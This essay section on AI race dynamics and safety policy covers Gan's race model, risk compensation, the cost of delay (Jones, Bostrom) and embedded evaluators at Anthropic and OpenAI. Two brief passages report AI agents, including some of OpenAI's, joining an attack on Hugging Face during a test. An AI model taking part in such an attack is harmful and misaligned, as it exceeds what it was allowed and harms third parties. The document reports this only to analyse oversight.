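In Gan's main scenario, the racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. A common rule that could add at most a year would cut the chance to 47%. Gan took the 75% from an AI Futures Project scenario, so these results aren't evidence that the danger is very great. They estimate what coordination could achieve if it is. Gan also set the strength of the competition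 so that each company would spend half its computing power on research.

In Gan's model, if one company slows to the coordinated pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Restraint still helps a little because the companies are all equally careful, so nobody more dangerous gains the lead. With three companies, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would have without it, and by speeding up if it is worth less.

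Gan also finds that the race would disappear if every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI models more capable, because nobody could then get ahead. But publication would also help foreign rivals, an effect that Gan's model does not include.

A company that is already ahead may be able to wait without losing its lead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a pattern of behaviour between two firms in which the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either that research or the other firm catches up. The firm behind always races. To follow this strategy, the leader has to know how far behind the other firm is, which is hard when companies keep their best models secret.

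Falling behind may also make people less careful. In the game that *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes, players who were losing chose the unsafe option more often, and players responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The game is only weak evidence about companies, which have boards, lawyers and reputations to consider. But it suggests that a careful developer could abandon its precautions once it is far enough behind.

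### Taking more risk because of a precaution

Risk compensation means responding to a safety measure by taking more risk. For example, a precaution might cut the harm from each use of an AI agent by 60%. If a company then doubles its use of agents, total harm still falls by a fifth. The precaution backfires only if use grows to more than two and a half times its original level.

Gan's companies offset part of every safety gain by racing faster. If safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the companies kept their pace, but it falls only to 66% because they speed up. Forcing each company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5% also makes them race faster, but still lowers the risk to 53.6%.

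Risk compensation doesn't happen everywhere. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises an older review by Hedlund, who found that it depends on how visible the measure is, how much protection people think it gives, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have. AI companies seem likely to compensate on all four counts. They choose and test their own precautions, competitors give them a reason to move faster, and they decide what to release.

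One commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* objects that people can relax only if they were already holding back. If developers would go at full speed regardless, safety work doesn't encourage them to go faster. The objection was stronger before 2026, when companies began to hold back some of their models. Anthropic, for example, kept Mythos-class models from the public until it judged its classifiers good enough, then put one on general sale. A condition for release should work this way, but it means that people received part of the classifiers' benefit as wider access rather than as lower risk.

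A safety rule for one company can also lead another to put less effort into safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that makes a general-purpose AI system and others that adapt it for particular uses. If regulators set a weak standard only for the companies that adapt the system, the finished product can become less safe, because the original developer leaves more of the safety work to them. In the model, stronger rules that cover both avoid this problem.

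### The safety tax

Developers are more likely to skip a precaution with a high safety tax, such as OpenAI's monitoring, which uses a lot of computing power.

A cheap precaution that most developers adopt can reduce total risk more than a more effective one that few can afford. Suppose all developers pose equal risks. If 30% of them adopt a precaution that halves the risk each poses, total risk falls by 15%. If 90% adopt one that lowers the risk each poses by 20%, total risk falls by 18%. Both reductions would be smaller if the developers who refuse a precaution are the most dangerous, as they may be.

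In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, argued that a company can get very large safety benefits with little burden if it chooses its measures well. He said competitors are more likely to copy a measure once someone has made it inexpensive and practical. He compared this to campaigns for cage-free eggs, which he had helped fund. Companies often agreed to buy such eggs after a few protesters turned up, because the change was inexpensive and the publicity was bad. He roughly estimated that they kept about half of their pledges, perhaps more.

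Amodei says safety practices can also spread through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Weaker rules can also spread by imitation, as GovAI's researchers feared when Anthropic loosened its promises.

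Both men have an interest in believing that Anthropic's strategy works, and Karnofsky pointed out that he is married to the company's president. Their account fits what happened with embedded evaluators, which Altman endorsed soon after Amodei proposed them. It is less convincing for expensive precautions such as a long delay. Karnofsky himself thinks that reducing risk to a low level will require government policy.

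Karnofsky also rejects the common view that AI companies would all slow down if they could agree to. He thinks many of them don't believe in the danger and would be delighted to see a competitor drop out. Four chief executives endorsed slower development in September 2026, which is some evidence against his view, though Zuckerberg's opposition supports it. If Karnofsky is right, a common rule would have to be compulsory.

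Developers can also directly reduce the disadvantages of safer designs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends improving the performance of these designs and measuring their disadvantages on realistic tasks. Some safer designs involve no trade-off. For example, models that write out their reasoning perform better and are easier to oversee, although this advantage will shrink if models learn to solve the same problems without writing anything down.

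Governments could subsidise computing power, but it is not obvious which developers they should help. In the economic model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), it is often better to subsidise the less careful developer, because the careful one won't give up as much safety to compete. But if one developer is much more careful than all the others, it can be better to subsidise that one.

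### The precautionary principle

People who favour caution sometimes appeal to the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious harm. Governments adopted a version of this, limited to cost-effective measures, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. In the strong form, nobody should go ahead with an activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

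The weak form is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle how much to spend or how long to wait. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that the strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing, when each might cause serious harm. Giving up nuclear power, for instance, prevents reactor accidents but may mean burning more coal, which also kills people.

His objection applies to AI because delay has dangers too. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists ways a pause could do harm. If it came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to pause later, when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the work into military projects with less outside scrutiny. Chips and methods could keep improving during the pause, causing AI to advance suddenly when the pause ended.

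In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle, under which people should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only if certain conditions hold. They must have no reliable probabilities and care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The other options must also have outcomes that they could not accept and that are realistic rather than merely imaginable.

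AI plausibly meets the first condition, since experts disagree enormously about the probability of catastrophe, and many would say it meets the last two. The second is harder to satisfy, because someone who expects AI to cure most diseases cares a great deal about what a permanent ban would give up. A delay of a year or two meets it more easily, since it only postpones most of the benefits. But if a delay would let a reckless developer take the lead, its worst outcome may be as bad as that of going ahead, and Gardiner's principle won't help anyone choose between them.

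### What delay costs

According to Bostrom, about 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and ageing. If AI could do the work of hundreds of millions of medical researchers, each year of delay might lead to many preventable deaths. People can take this seriously and still want to go slowly, because a catastrophe might leave no one alive, while a cure that comes late still saves everyone who falls ill afterwards.

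The harm to patients from slowing AI may also be smaller than it first appears. New drugs need human trials and factories as well as researchers. Many people already die of treatable diseases because they can't afford treatment. Governments could also slow general-purpose AI while letting specialised medical systems continue, though an AI that was very good at designing viruses would itself be dangerous.

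Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build AI and asks how much of its income a country should spend on making it safer. US government agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. Jones expresses the best level of spending as:

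spending / consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

With deliberately low inputs, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%. The 0.01 means that spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01%, and 180 is the value of an average American's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

His full model starts with a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The answer changes considerably with the assumptions:

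| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with varied inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations but zero in a third, mainly where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

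The least certain input is how much a given amount of spending lowers the risk. Nobody has measured this, and a country that suddenly spent 15.8% of its GDP on AI safety would soon run out of people qualified to do the work. The case for spending much more than companies do now is stronger than the case for any particular percentage, because a company pays the full cost of its precautions but gets only a small part of the benefit.

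Jones's main case counts only people already alive, so his argument doesn't depend on concern for future generations. It also doesn't depend on AI's benefits, which would matter to someone deciding whether to build AI at all.

In the main scenario of *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), AI raises economic growth to 30% a year, but society should still develop it only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%. Under Bostrom's simplest model, a risk of up to 97% would be acceptable.

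The main reason for this enormous gap is what each model counts as AI's benefit. Extra wealth matters less and less to people as they get richer, so even extraordinary growth can't justify much risk of death. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would also let people live far longer. He gives the average person 40 more years without it, and about 1,400 with it if medicine kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy if:

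(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. But the comparison is with never building superintelligence, so it can't be used to decide whether to wait a few years. Bostrom uses a second model for that question, in which safety work gradually lowers the risk while people keep dying. In this model, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work lowers the risk enough to outweigh that year's deaths.

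Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year. With Bostrom's lifespans and all future years valued equally, the best time to launch is after about three years, when the risk is still about 10%. The best wait is longest when safety work is fairly slow, because very fast work soon leaves little to gain by waiting, while very slow work reduces the risk too little to justify a long wait.

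One simplification makes waiting look more harmful than it is. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of one person in 40, or 2.5% a year. The world's actual death rate, at 170,000 deaths a day, is only about 0.8% a year, because most people are not close to death. At that lower rate, the same example gives a wait of about eight years and a launch risk of about 3%.

Bostrom finds that it is often best to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks and months after researchers have the real system to study. The strategy assumes that the finished system does no great harm before launch. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, which makes that assumption harder to believe.

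*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares the risk that a pause removes later with the risk of keeping the system during the pause. If a month of safety work removes 8% of a remaining 20% risk, it lowers the risk by 1.6 percentage points. That justifies a month's pause if keeping the system that long poses a 1% risk, but not if it poses a 2% risk.

The most disputed assumption is that only people alive today count. In a discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the LessWrong forum, critics replied that living people also want their children to be happy and humanity to continue. One argued that Bostrom's assumptions largely decide the answer, since a model will favour gambling on AI if only present lives count and only AI can extend them. Others thought he had neglected outcomes worse than death and medical research without superintelligence.

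Bostrom answered that he was working out what one moral view implies, not giving his final opinion. He thinks governments act more as if they care about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. That describes what governments do, not what they should do. The critics' point about people's own wishes also stands even if future people have no claims of their own. In earlier work that did count future generations, Bostrom found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction.

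Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's new paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his results don't by themselves imply any policy. The results also hide disagreements among people alive today, since old or seriously ill people have more to gain from an early launch than young and healthy people, who can more easily wait.

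### Checking whether companies comply

Promises don't lower risk if companies break them or would have done the same things anyway. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House. A year later, MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) found that the companies were doing more to test their own models by attacking them and to label AI-generated content. But Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who reviewed the companies' replies, said it was unclear whether the commitments had caused these changes.

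On 29 September 2026, six companies signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have an independent outsider assess their safety practices. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so in his model it doesn't slow the race.

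A purely self-interested company keeps a promise only if breaking it would cost more than it gains:

chance of getting caught × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose ignoring a 60-day waiting period would be worth $200 million to a company. If inspectors catch 30% of violations, the penalty has to exceed about $670 million to deter the company, but if they catch 80%, it only has to exceed $250 million. Better inspection can therefore make up for weaker penalties, but it can't replace them. Bad publicity is a penalty too, provided inspectors can publish what they find.

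Embedded evaluators are meant to raise the chance that a company is caught if it breaks its safety commitments. Amodei wants them to check whether each frontier company keeps those commitments, to report incidents, and to examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. They could check a waiting period by reading the records of which model ran which job, and a claimed delay by comparing planning documents with the date training started.

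By October, six METR staff had access at Anthropic similar to that of the company's own risk assessment team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic's employees are allowed to tell them almost anything except users' data, legal matters and details of model architecture. Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that the METR staff also have company laptops, office space and internal tools.

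Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in categories fixed in advance. METR may tell readers about these removals as long as it doesn't reveal the information. Evaluators fall into three tiers, and METR is the only one in the highest. Those in the middle tier get less information but can publish without permission, while those in the lowest do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

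Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. By that standard, Accenture is a poor choice, however good its staff are. Anthropic accepts that nobody has yet settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding.

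OpenAI committed to embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic and has brought in the team from Apollo Research. In October, while it was still finalising contracts with assessors, it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and one of the dismissed men said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

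The other signatories of the White House accord promised outside assessment, which can be done without lasting access. As of early December, two leading companies therefore had embedded evaluation under way, on terms they had agreed to and could withdraw.

Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent because some government supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it and that banks cooperate because they fear large fines. He thinks a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

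Karpf also expects pay to weaken evaluators' independence. If Anthropic paid them as much as its own engineers, they would depend on the company they were judging. If they earned a fifth as much as the engineers doing similar work beside them, many would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the industry should not design its own oversight.

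In his November essay, Amodei partly answers this by calling for a law that would require every frontier company to have embedded evaluators. METR has also published findings that were awkward for its hosts, including how many of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. But Karpf is right that a company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, which is when outsiders most need access. A law could let a public body choose the evaluators, pay them from a fee on all frontier companies, and bar them from working for those companies for some years afterwards.

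Even fully independent evaluators would be better at checking what a company did than whether its model is safe. They can confirm that the company ran a promised test or waited the promised number of days. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to know whether a test result means much outside the test setting.
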